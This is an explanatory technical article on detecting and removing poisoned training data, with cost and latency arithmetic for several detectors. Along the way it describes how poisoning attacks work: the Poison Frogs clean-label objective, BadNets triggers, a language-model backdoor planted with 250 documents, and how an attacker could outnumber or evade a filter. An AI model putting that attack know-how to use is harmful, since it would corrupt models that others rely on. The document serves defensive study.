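# Sanitizing training data against poisoning in real time: detection accuracy and latency

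## What sanitization does and how much time it has

Training-data sanitization means detecting malicious examples in a training set and removing or correcting them before a machine-learning model learns from them. An example is one item of training data, such as an image with its label or a question with its answer. Sanitization defends against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples to make the trained model misbehave. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists sanitization as one of six families of defence. The other five change the training procedure, inspect the trained model, clean it, reconstruct the attacker's trigger, or filter inputs once the model is in use.

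Many deployed models learn from data that keep arriving, whereas textbook sanitization assumes a fixed dataset. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists three such systems that attackers poisoned in practice: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users and went offline within a day of its release in 2016; Google's Gmail spam filter; and the malware-classification service VirusTotal. In all three cases, the attackers acted after the initial release and relied on the model being updated with the data they sent.

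### Label flipping, clean-label attacks and backdoors

In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes the labels but not the data. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, relabelled airplane photographs as birds so that the trained model would tend to call airplanes birds. When they relabelled dogs as cats, with 40% of the data holders malicious, the model stopped recognising dogs altogether, yet its overall accuracy across ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Someone monitoring only overall accuracy could easily mistake that drop for ordinary variation.

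A clean-label attack works even when every label is correct. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked a classifier that separates dogs from fish. The attacker picks a target image t, say a particular fish that the model should mistake for a dog, and a base image b of a dog. A search then finds the image x that minimises

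‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of numbers that the network's next-to-last layer computes for an image. The first term pulls the poison towards the target fish inside the network. The second keeps it looking like the original dog to a human eye, and β sets the balance between them. A person who labels the result writes "dog", correctly. Training then moves the model's decision boundary until the poison falls on the dog side, and the fish next to it goes along.

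The attack succeeded with one poisoned image in all 1,099 trials, and accuracy on other images dropped by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The setting favoured the attacker because only the last layer of a pretrained network was trained, and that layer had more weights than there were training examples. When Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of a different network, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

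A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a street-sign detector that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a particular sticker on it. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images and labels them as the class the model is meant to output. A yellow Post-it note worked as a trigger, and accuracy on ordinary signs dropped by less than 1%. Ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor, because the test images have no sticker. The usual measure of harm is the attack success rate, which is how often the trained model does what the attacker wanted on the attacker's inputs, in this case stop signs with the sticker.

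### Fit, score, threshold

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe a general procedure that covers a wide range of detectors. The defender first fits a detector by computing some description of the data from the data themselves. In their simplest case, that description is the centroid of each class, which is the average of all examples with that label. The defender then scores each example, here by its distance from the centroid of its own class, discards those that score above a threshold, and trains on the rest. One common choice is to set the threshold to remove a fixed share of each class, such as the most distant 5%.

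In a spam filter, each example might be the word counts of one email. The detector gives a high score to an email labelled "legitimate" if its word counts are far from those of the average legitimate email. It cannot distinguish an email that an attacker mislabelled from one whose author writes oddly.

Sanitization assumes, as Cinà and colleagues put it, that poisoned examples must differ from the rest to affect training. This is plausible, but the difference need not be visible in the raw data. The poisoned dog of Shafahi and colleagues looks like a dog, but the network represents it as something close to a fish. Many detectors therefore compute scores from a network's internal features, so someone has to obtain or train that network before scoring can begin. NIST notes that such methods work better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data, and less well against stealthy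 attacks.

The defender does not know which examples are clean, so they must fit the detector to clean and poisoned data together. The poisoned examples therefore shift the averages from which their own distance is measured. The tests against attackers who know the filter address how such attackers can exploit this.

*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) defines sanitization as identifying, removing or revising poisoned data points. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) revises sensor data by correcting its labels. It corrects only flagged examples, but if the detector flags a clean example by mistake, the correction can give it a wrong label.

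### A check before local training

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which can be devices or organisations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) give Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, as a deployed example in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*. In each round of training, a server sends the current model to a selection of clients, each client trains it on its own data (local training), and each sends back only its model update. The server combines the updates, typically by averaging them, and sends the result to clients for the next round. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated 50 clients, of which five took part in each of 200 rounds.

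*GShield* (2025) points out that updates are hard to verify because the server typically sees neither the clients' data nor how they trained. Data poisoning enters at local training, so the natural time to sanitize the data is just before that, on the client, which holds the raw examples. The check then has to run on the client's hardware, which may be a phone or a sensor, and its running time delays the client's update.

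Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *SCRUB-FL*, criticise defences of this type for filtering only once, before the first round, and for relying on known attack patterns. However, a client that gathers new data between rounds can repeat the filtering each time, although each repeat takes additional time.

A malicious client would presumably not run such a check, but checking on the client can still help honest clients, which may unknowingly hold poisoned examples because they collect data from sources they do not control. *ProtegoFed* (2026) starts from the case where poisoned examples are scattered across all clients, including the benign ones.

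### The measures of time

*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) observes that work on poisoning defences usually ignores the computing load or considers it only as time, such as added latency. Even figures given in seconds can measure quite different things.

Setup work is the work needed before a detector can score any example, such as training the network that supplies the features. Work per example is the further work needed to score each one. Throughput is the number of examples a detector can process per second. If w identical workers (processors, or copies of the detector) each take c seconds per example, throughput is w/c, so one worker taking 30 milliseconds per example handles about 33 a second. Batch size is the number of examples the detector inspects together.

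Latency is the time from an example's arrival to the decision to keep or drop it. It has up to three parts: the wait for a batch to fill, the wait for a free worker, and the computation itself. A reported figure of 30 milliseconds per example usually covers only the computation, because the two waits depend on how fast data arrive in a particular deployment. Adding workers raises throughput but doesn't shorten the 30 milliseconds unless the computation for a single example can be split.

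### Three time budgets

When the defender cleans a fixed dataset once, only the total time matters. This is the setup time, plus the time per example multiplied by the number of examples and divided by the number of workers. A million examples at 30 milliseconds each take 30,000 seconds on one worker, or eight hours and twenty minutes, so the job can run overnight. Because no one is waiting for any particular result, a detector ten times slower may still be acceptable if it finds more poison.

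Periodic retraining is the middle case, in which data accumulate and the operator updates the model at intervals. NIST mentions attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant because its normal signals drift. An example can wait until the next retraining, so latency is rarely the problem, but throughput still is. A feed of 200 examples a second delivers 17.28 million a day. At 30 milliseconds each, they need 144 hours of computing, which is six workers running around the clock. Retraining weekly instead of daily doesn't reduce the number of workers needed, because they have seven times as many examples to process in that time.

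Sanitization has the least time when a model learns from each batch as it arrives. The check must finish before the update, or the model trains on unchecked data. If the detector falls behind, the operator can delay training, discard data, or let some through unchecked, and the last option would help an attacker. *Online AutoML* (2026), citing an earlier survey, describes systems on small devices that depend on live data as particularly vulnerable, because they have no offline checkpoint for validating the data.

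Setup time also matters much more in some of these cases than in others. If fitting a detector takes ten minutes, spreading that over a million examples adds a negligible 0.6 milliseconds each. If the operator refits for every batch of 1,000, it adds 0.6 seconds each, twenty times the scoring time in the calculations above. In practice, a detector for a stream has to reuse an old fit or update it quickly, and the incoming data may no longer resemble the data used for an old fit.

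### When the queue grows

The same feed of 200 examples a second might instead need a decision on each example as soon as possible. At 30 milliseconds per example, every second brings 200 × 0.03 = 6 seconds of work. Five workers can process about 167 examples a second, so the backlog grows by about 33 a second, or 120,000 an hour. Six workers match the average load exactly, but the queue still tends to grow without limit over time because arrivals are uneven. Workers lose processing time when they sit idle in quiet moments, and they have no spare capacity to clear the backlog from busy ones.

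Keeping the queue stable requires at least seven workers, which together can handle about 233 examples a second and are busy 86% of the time. If the detector stops for one minute, 12,000 examples pile up. Seven workers clear them in about six minutes after it restarts, while six would never clear them. Bursts will still cause some waiting with seven workers, so an operator with a strict latency limit would want more.

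A slow feed has the opposite problem, because the detector has to wait for enough examples. If it needs batches of 1,000 and examples arrive at 10 a second, a batch takes about 100 seconds to fill before any computing starts. The first example waits nearly all of that time and the average one about 50 seconds. Faster hardware cannot shorten this wait. At 200 examples a second, the same batch fills in five seconds, so an identical detector could seem fast on a busy server and slow on a single client.

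The obvious remedy is a smaller batch, but it may contain too few poisoned examples to compare. If one example in 1,000 is poisoned and poisoned examples arrive at random, a batch of 1,000 contains one on average. About 37% of such batches contain none, and only about 26% contain two or more. A detector that looks for a cluster of similar poisoned examples would therefore have no cluster to find in roughly three batches out of four.

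### What the error rates mean when poison is rare

Two rates describe how well a detector separates poisoned from clean data. Recall is the share of poisoned examples it flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples it wrongly flags. The share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned also depends on how much of the data was poisoned to begin with.

Consider a million examples of which 0.1% are poisoned, and a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

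| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 950 poisoned examples and discards 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than one in eleven flagged examples is poisoned. Overall accuracy, the share of all examples classified correctly, is 99.0%, but a detector that flags nothing would score 99.9%. Detection accuracy alone is therefore close to useless when poison is rare, and recall and the false positive rate have to appear together.

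The effect of wrongly flagging 9,990 clean examples depends on what happens to them. Discarding 1% of a large and varied dataset probably does little harm, though the discarded examples may include unusual ones that the model has few other chances to learn from. Having people review all the flagged examples would take about 182 hours at one minute each. If an automatic repair step wrongly alters one in ten of the clean examples it receives, it creates 999 bad ones, about as many as the attacker put in.

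A threshold that removes a fixed 5% does worse by this measure. It discards 50,000 examples, at least 49,000 of them clean, however accurate the scores are.

Real poisoning rates can be far below 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. At that rate, a million examples of equal length would include one or two poisoned ones, and the detector above would discard about 6,600 clean examples for each poisoned one it caught.

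Whether the 50 poisoned examples that slip through are enough depends on the attack. A single surviving image would have been enough against the dog-and-fish classifier. Souly and colleagues, however, saw no successful attack with 100 documents, so a filter that removed 95% of 250 would probably have stopped that backdoor. An attacker who expected the filter would need to plant around 5,000 documents for 250 to survive. This assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch each document, but a capable attacker will try to plant ones it is less likely to catch.

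## What the analysis of algorithms says a detector must cost

The calculations above assumed 30 milliseconds per example. The real figure depends on what the detector computes, and counting operations gives a fair estimate of it before running the detector on a particular machine. The usual unit is the multiply-add, one multiplication followed by one addition, because comparing or projecting lists of numbers consists almost entirely of these steps.

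### Retraining with and without the candidate

The most direct way to learn whether an example does harm is to train on it and measure the effect. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did this for SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its users' email, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact, draws 20 emails for training and 50 for validation from the existing pool. It trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the candidate email, then compares their mistakes on the 50. After five rounds with fresh samples, it rejects the candidate if adding it causes a large average increase in mistakes.

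The method targets spam emails that contain a whole dictionary, which teach the filter that ordinary words are signs of spam. In a small preliminary test, it flagged every such email and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Adding an attack email to the training data reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam.

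Each candidate requires ten trainings and 500 classifications. If the defender reuses the same five samples for every candidate, they can do half of this work just once, during setup. SpamBayes trains by counting words, so the amount of computation is manageable. For a neural network that takes one minute to train, ten trainings for each of a million candidates would take 19 years on one machine.

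The tiny training set also makes the test more sensitive, because one email among 21 is nearly 5% of the data. The effect of one email among 10,000 would probably be too small to distinguish from noise.

The method fails against what Nelson and colleagues call a focused attack. The attacker sends spam containing the words of one future email, such as a competitor's bid, so that the filter will block that email. The method misses the attack because the targeted email is not in the validation set. A backdoor should escape detection for the same reason, since clean validation data lack the trigger.

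### Per-example gradients

A gradient describes how a model's error on an example changes as each of the model's parameters changes, and training uses it to adjust those parameters. A detector can flag examples whose gradients are unusually large or point in an unusual direction. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the network on the input, and a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation. Training on an example once requires the same two passes, so checking a whole dataset this way takes about as long as training on it one more time.

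When a model learns from each batch as it arrives, the extra arithmetic can be much smaller because the operator can compute each gradient once, inspect it, and use it for the update if it passes.

Memory is the harder constraint. Training software normally adds up the gradients of a batch and keeps only the sum, but a detector that compares gradients has to store each one separately. For a network with 10 million parameters, at four bytes per number, 64 gradients occupy 2.56 gigabytes and 5,000 occupy 200 gigabytes. To save memory, the defender can store only the last layer's part of each gradient. With 512 inputs and ten classes, that part has 5,120 numbers, so 5,000 gradients take about 100 megabytes. However, the detector then does not account for an example's effect on the earlier layers.

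### Nearest-neighbour comparison

A comparison-based detector compares each example with many others. The simplest kind measures the distance from each example to the rest and flags those that are far from all the others, or whose nearest neighbours mostly have a different label.

If each example is a list of 512 features, computing the distance between two examples takes about 512 multiply-adds. Comparing every pair among 5,000 examples requires about 12.5 million distances, or 6.4 billion multiply-adds. A million examples need about 256 trillion, because a dataset 200 times larger has about 40,000 times as many pairs. Approximate search methods can skip most of the pairs but may miss some true neighbours.

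On a stream, the defender can instead compare each new example with a fixed reference set. With 5,000 stored examples, this takes 2.56 million multiply-adds per new example, however long the stream runs.

### Spectral signatures

Spectral filtering does not compare pairs of examples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) observe in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoored class contains many correctly labelled examples and a few that the attacker mislabelled. The trigger predicts the label of the mislabelled examples very well, so a network trained on the data tends to amplify the trigger's signal in its internal features. The two groups end up far apart, and the class varies most along the line between them.

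The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, run all n examples with that label through the network and record the features R(xᵢ) from a late layer.
3. Compute the average R̂ of those features and subtract it from each.
4. Find the direction v, a vector of length one, along which the centred features vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred example per row.
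5. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the class average measured along v alone.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned ones.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

This should work when the averages of the poisoned and clean groups are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of the class, Δ the difference between the two averages, and σ² the largest variance of either group in any direction. Mixing the groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along the line between their averages. Tran and colleagues prove that if ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the score misclassifies less than a fraction ε of each group.

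The condition therefore requires a greater distance when poison is rarer, about 11σ at 5% poisoning, 24σ at 1% and 77σ at 0.1%. It is sufficient but may not be necessary, because the constants in the proof are not optimized.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photographs in each of ten classes. In their main results with 250 poisoned images, the filter left between 0 and 57 of them in the data. Retraining then brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data, so the backdoor failed even when 23% of the poisoned images remained.

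A defender who follows the procedure for all ten classes removes 375 images from each, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those are clean, which is 7% of the clean training set.

### The cost of scoring and the cost of features

Power iteration finds v with little computation. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the feature matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, rescales the result and repeats. With 5,000 examples and 512 features, each multiplication takes 2.56 million multiply-adds, so 20 steps of two multiplications each take about 102 million. Computing the scores adds another 2.56 million. The total is about a sixtieth of the computation needed to compare all pairs.

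Twenty steps should be plenty when the signature is strong. In one poisoned class of bird images, Tran and colleagues measured the two largest singular values as 1,613 and 1,207. Each step shrinks the error by at least their ratio, so 20 steps shrink it more than 300-fold.

Extracting the features takes far more computation than scoring the images. The network in that experiment has 15 residual units, which normally contain two convolutional layers each. Each layer needs about 2.4 million multiply-adds for a 32-by-32 image, so one image takes about 70 million. Extracting features for 5,000 images takes 350 billion, over 3,000 times as many as scoring them. Training the network on 50,000 images for, say, 100 passes takes about a million times as many as scoring all ten classes.

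Training a network on the suspect data is hard to skip. When Tran and colleagues applied the same method directly to the images, the signal was too weak to detect. Spectral signatures for program code also require this training, and the procedure in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) begins by training a code model on the suspect data. A defender who already has a suitable network could skip the training, but a network that has never learned the trigger may not amplify its signal.

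Some detectors in this family also need a lot of computation to score examples. *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) learns a weight for each example and then splits the weights into two clusters. It is designed for attacks in which spectral scores fail to separate poisoned examples from clean ones. The paper gives the method's running time as O(mt + m³ + n³) for m examples, n features and t iterations of a fitting step, where O(·) means "at most proportional to". Doubling the number of examples multiplies the m³ term by eight. At 5,000 examples that term is 125 billion, before any constant factor. The formula is an upper limit, and power iteration could probably avoid much of the computation because the weights are themselves a top eigenvector.

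### Robust means by repeated filtering

One round of spectral filtering can miss poison, because a few extreme examples may determine v while other poisoned examples lie in a different direction. Robust statistics has a more careful version of the idea, which estimates the average of the clean data when a share ε of the sample may be arbitrary.

The filtering algorithm computes the data's average and direction of greatest variance. If the variance in that direction is no larger than clean data would produce, the algorithm stops, because outliers that shifted the average far would also have increased the variance. Otherwise it removes or downweights examples far from the average in that direction, using a rule that removes more outliers than clean examples. It then recomputes the average and direction from what remains.

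All this depends on having enough examples to measure variance in d dimensions, where d is the number of features. The finite-sample version of Tran and colleagues' theorem requires n, the number of examples, to be at least a constant times d log n / ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction. If the unknown constant is one, 512 features and 1% poisoning call for about 690,000 examples of a single class. In the experiments, the layer concerned had at least 64 features, for which the formula gives about 12,000 examples at 5% poisoning, but the filter worked with little more than 5,000. The formula is therefore more useful as a guide to how the requirement grows.

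Repeated filtering is also why older methods keep the entire dataset in memory, since each round needs the examples that survived all the earlier ones. A dataset of 690,000 examples with 512 features each, at four bytes per number, takes up 1.4 gigabytes. The algorithm could store the filters instead, each a direction and a threshold, but it would then have to read the data again in every round. Many methods need on the order of d rounds, so the filters would take up about d² numbers.

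*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) analyses four methods that adjust the weights of examples and need one top eigenvector per step. For 690,000 examples with 512 features, finding that eigenvector with 20 rounds of power iteration takes about 14 billion multiply-adds. With three of the methods, the error from stopping after T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The fourth needs only four times as many, but each step takes more computation. The guarantee on that error also worsens with the length of the longest feature vector, which an attacker may be able to influence, so it would make sense to discard implausibly long vectors first.

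### One pass over the data

A detector on a stream may see each example only once. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gave the first efficient single-pass algorithm for robust mean estimation whose memory grows almost in proportion to the data's dimension, d. Earlier methods with comparable accuracy needed memory that grew at least as fast as d². The algorithm runs a small number of rounds, storing only the filters and using fresh examples each time. Its running time is nearly proportional to the amount of data it reads.

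The algorithm saves memory but needs more data. When the clean data have bounded variance, it needs d²/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants, where d is the number of features and ε is the fraction of data that is poisoned. With 512 features and 1% poisoning, that is about 26 million examples, or 36 hours of a feed that delivers 200 a second.

For features of this size, saving memory is hardly worthwhile, since d² numbers take up only about a megabyte. Memory would matter for full gradients, where d may be 10 million, but then the algorithm would need around 10¹⁶ examples. The algorithm looks like a poor fit for a detector in either case.

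The algorithm outputs an estimate of the average at the end of the pass, but a defender needs a decision on each example. The defender could apply the stored filters to examples that arrive later, at 512 multiply-adds per filter, but the filters come too late for the examples that the algorithm used to build them.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance, and robust PCA estimates that direction for the clean data when outliers are mixed in. In *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) reduce the running time from about nd² to about nd/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, with close to the best possible accuracy. Simple filtering can be slow because each round may remove only the few outliers along one direction. The faster algorithm filters along a random mixture of the leading directions,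 which makes it hard for an attacker to place poison where the filter will miss it.

Their streaming version needs roughly d/ε numbers in memory, where earlier methods needed at least d²/ε². For 512 features and 1% poisoning, that is about 200 kilobytes instead of 10 gigabytes, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

The guarantees assume different attackers. The fast PCA algorithm that keeps its data in memory works under strong contamination, in which the attacker inspects the clean sample and then replaces up to a share ε of it. Both streaming algorithms assume total-variation contamination, in which the attacker distorts the source of the data by at most ε in advance and every example then comes independently from the distorted source. This assumption fails if the attacker sends all the poison in one burst or changes tactics halfway through, or if the clean data drift over time.

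### Accuracy that may be out of reach

More computing time does not always improve accuracy much. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) studies algorithms that use the data only through averages of functions over it, obtained to limited precision. These statistical-query algorithms include spectral methods, filtering and many others in common use.

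If an attacker corrupts a fraction ε of the data from a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution with a known standard deviation of one in every direction, an algorithm with unlimited time can still estimate the mean to within an error proportional to ε. The polynomial-time filtering algorithm achieves an error proportional to ε√log(1/ε). Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a statistical-query algorithm needs at least d^(c·(log 1/ε)^(1/4)) operations, for some constant c, to reach an error proportional to ε. No polynomial in d and 1/ε bounds this number of operations.

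At realistic poisoning rates, the loss of accuracy is modest. For ε = 1%, the factor √log(1/ε) is about 2.1, so the fast algorithm's error is perhaps twice that of the ideal one. The loss is greater when the defender does not know the spread of the clean data, as is usual. Oliveira and colleagues note that efficient filtering methods then have an additional error of about √ε times the largest standard deviation. At 1% poisoning, that is 0.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.02 when the spread is known. Statistical-query bounds suggest that no efficient method of this type can do better with fewer than about d² examples.

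The bound for the mean applies only when the attacker can remove good examples as well as add bad ones. In Huber's contamination model, where the attacker can only add examples, a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an error proportional to ε. Someone who sends poisoned emails to a spam filter is closer to this weaker attacker.

These bounds apply to only one class of methods, so they do not prove that the task is hard for every algorithm. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) points out that lattice basis reduction, a technique that exploits exact arithmetic patterns in data, beats every efficient statistical-query algorithm on certain problems. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) explains that lattice methods break down if the data contain even slight noise, so for a while there was good reason to think the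 bounds could still be a sound guide for noisy data.

Two results from 2026 make that reply less convincing. Both concern the low-degree method, a related source of hardness evidence that tests whether simple polynomials of the data can detect a hidden pattern. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) presents a problem that looks hard by this measure but is solved quickly by a simple, noise-tolerant algorithm. In the easiest version, a small share of the data sits at a single point, and the algorithm looks for it there. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that efficient statistical-query algorithms also fail on a version of the problem. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then disproved the general conjecture that low-degree failure implies hardness for noisy, symmetric problems.

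Neither result provides a better robust mean estimator. A defender can reasonably take the statistical-query bounds as describing what known methods can achieve, though a different kind of method might do better.

### How much poison a batch contains

Even unlimited computing cannot make up for a lack of poisoned examples in a small batch. At a poisoning rate of 1%, ten times the rate in the earlier example, the chance that a batch of 64 contains none is still 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. The table also shows how long each batch takes to fill at 10 examples a second.

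| Batch size | No poison | One poisoned example | Two or more | Time to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 53% | 34% | 13% | 6 seconds |
| 256 | 8% | 20% | 73% | 26 seconds |
| 1,024 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 102 seconds |

In 87% of batches of 64, a comparison-based detector has no pair of poisoned examples to match. A lone poisoned example may still stand out, but so may an unusual clean one. Detection is harder still with spectral signatures, because they treat each label separately, and a batch of 64 with ten equally common labels averages only six or seven examples per label.

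Small batches also distort the measurement of variance. Suppose 64 clean examples have 512 independent Gaussian features, with a true variance of one in every direction. Random matrix theory predicts that the largest variance a detector measures in any direction will be about (1 + √(512/64))², or 14.7. With 5,000 examples it is about 1.7. The direction v in a small batch therefore mostly reflects chance, and a moderate amount of poison will not change it.

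Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a limit of this kind that holds for every algorithm, however long it runs. The task is to decide whether the mean of Gaussian data with d features has shifted. The number of examples needed grows with √d on clean data, but with d if the shifted data may also contain a small share of arbitrary examples. For 512 features, √d is only about 23, so requiring robustness can by itself force a detector to wait for a much larger batch.

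A defender can avoid some of the waiting by comparing each arrival with stored examples, or by scoring it along a direction v computed earlier. The second option takes only 512 multiply-adds once the features are available. It turns the method into a single-example detector, which scores each example independently of the others in its batch. Its accuracy then depends on how well the stored data matches current data and on whether the stored data contained enough poison to reveal the pattern.

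### Constants, hardware and real data

Asymptotic results describe how running time grows as the problem gets large, and they can mislead at a particular size. In robust PCA, for example, a running time of nd/ε² is shorter than nd² only if d is greater than 1/ε². At 1% poisoning, 1/ε² is 10,000, so with 512 features the older and supposedly slower formula gives the smaller number. Both formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors, which could make either algorithm the faster one.

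Operation counts also leave out the hardware. The feature matrix for 5,000 examples occupies about 10 megabytes, and 20 steps of power iteration read it 40 times. A processor that performs 100 billion multiply-adds a second and reads 20 gigabytes of memory a second needs one millisecond for the arithmetic and about 20 milliseconds to fetch the data, unless the matrix fits in its cache. Operation counts can show that computing features takes more work than computing scores, but a figure in milliseconds has to come from a timed experiment.

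The theorems also assume data with fewer extreme values than most networks produce. The robust PCA guarantee holds for subgaussian data, in which extreme values are about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution or rarer. For mean estimation, Oliveira and colleagues require only finite variance, and their guarantees improve when extreme values are rarer.

Real classes may also consist of several distinct groups, which could create a strong direction of variance even without poison. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into one "pets" class and planting a backdoor in it. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight of those runs. This is encouraging, but two groups of animals are an easier test than a class with many rare kinds of example.

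## Timed comparisons on fixed datasets

Operation counts suggest that obtaining features takes far more time than scoring them. Timed experiments confirm this for several detectors, but for others the two stages take similar amounts of time, partly because software seldom uses a fast processor's full capacity.

### Testing predictions with noise

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) separately timed the two stages of their image detector, Randomized Probability Perturbation. The method relies on attackers designing triggers to work reliably. Adding random noise to an image with a trigger therefore usually changes the network's prediction very little, while the prediction for a clean image tends to shift more.

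The defender first trains a preliminary network on the suspect data, for long enough that it learns any backdoor. For each image x, the network outputs a list of probabilities p(x), one per class. The defender then makes J noisy copies of the image and computes the score

(1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|

where εⱼ is the noise in copy j and the maximum runs over the classes k. A low score means that the prediction barely moved, and the detector flags images that score at or below a threshold. Lin and colleagues found three noisy copies sufficient, so each image takes four forward passes.

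To set the threshold, the defender needs 100 images known to be clean. They score these images in the same way and take the sixth-lowest score. If clean training images behave like the calibration images, the false positive rate should be at most about 6%.

On CIFAR-10, training the preliminary network took 9.64 minutes on one A100 data-centre GPU. Scoring took 0.0162 seconds per image, or 13.5 minutes for all 50,000 images. Together, training and scoring took about 23 minutes, or 28 milliseconds per image.

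Setup takes a much larger share of the time on datasets that need a bigger network. The scoring totals below are the time per image multiplied by the size of each balanced training set.

| Dataset | Images | Setup | Scoring per image | Scoring in total | Setup share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 1.3 min | 6 ms | 6 min | 17% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 73,257 | 8.9 min | 15 ms | 19 min | 32% |
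| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 9.6 min | 16 ms | 14 min | 42% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 50 classes | 25,000 | 219 min | 26 ms | 11 min | 95% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | about 13,000 | 142 min | 36 ms | 8 min | 95% |

The last dataset takes about twice as long per image as CIFAR-10, but about 25 times as long once setup is included.

The scoring times also look too long for the work involved. Lin and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network for 100 passes over the data in 578 seconds, or about 0.12 milliseconds per image per pass, including the backward pass. At that speed, four forward passes should take about 0.15 milliseconds, roughly a hundredth of the 16.2 milliseconds reported. The most likely explanation is that the software scored images one at a time, which leaves most of a GPU idle.

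If so, scoring many images together could cut the 13.5 minutes to well under a minute. This would not affect accuracy, because each image's score is independent of the others in the batch. The 16 milliseconds would still be a fair estimate of the computing time for an image that arrives alone.

### Less training, lower recall

Lin and colleagues also tested preliminary networks at earlier stages of training, which shows the trade-off between time and accuracy. The attack was a BadNets backdoor, with a visible trigger and changed labels. The times in the table assume that training time is proportional to the number of passes.

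| Passes over the data | Setup | Setup and scoring | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 min | 15.4 min | 88.1% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 4.8 min | 18.3 min | 96.0% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 9.6 min | 23.1 min | 98.5% | 4.5% |

Stopping at 50 passes saves almost five minutes but lets more poisoned images through, 4.0% instead of 1.5%. The full training seems well worth the wait for a one-off cleaning job, but the choice would be harder on a dataset where setup takes hours.

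Like spectral signatures, this detector depends on a network that has learned the backdoor. The defender therefore has to retrain the network to catch new triggers, which means repeating the setup when data arrives in a stream.

Recall was between 89% and 99% for the ten attacks on balanced CIFAR-10, but false positive rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, and most were above the 6% bound. One possible reason is that the preliminary network was trained on the images it inspects but not on the calibration images. Its predictions for familiar images are probably steadier, so more of them fall below the threshold. When Lin and colleagues drew both the calibration and test images from a held-out pool, false positive rates stayed within the bound.

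Unequal class sizes made detection harder. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest, recall for the BadNets attack fell to 84.3% even after 100 passes, and the false positive rate was 15.4%.

Even on balanced data, the fully trained detector would discard more than 2,200 clean images to catch about 148 of the 150 poisoned ones among the 50,000.

### Where older detectors spend their time

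In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) timed their method and five existing detectors on CIFAR-10, using an RTX 2080 Ti, an older consumer GPU.

| Method | Setup | Scoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class average, in pixels | none | 10 s | 10 s |
| Early training loss | none | 210 s | 3.5 min |
| Meta-Sift | none | 500 s | 8.3 min |
| Spectral filtering | 5,411 s | 15 s | 90 min |
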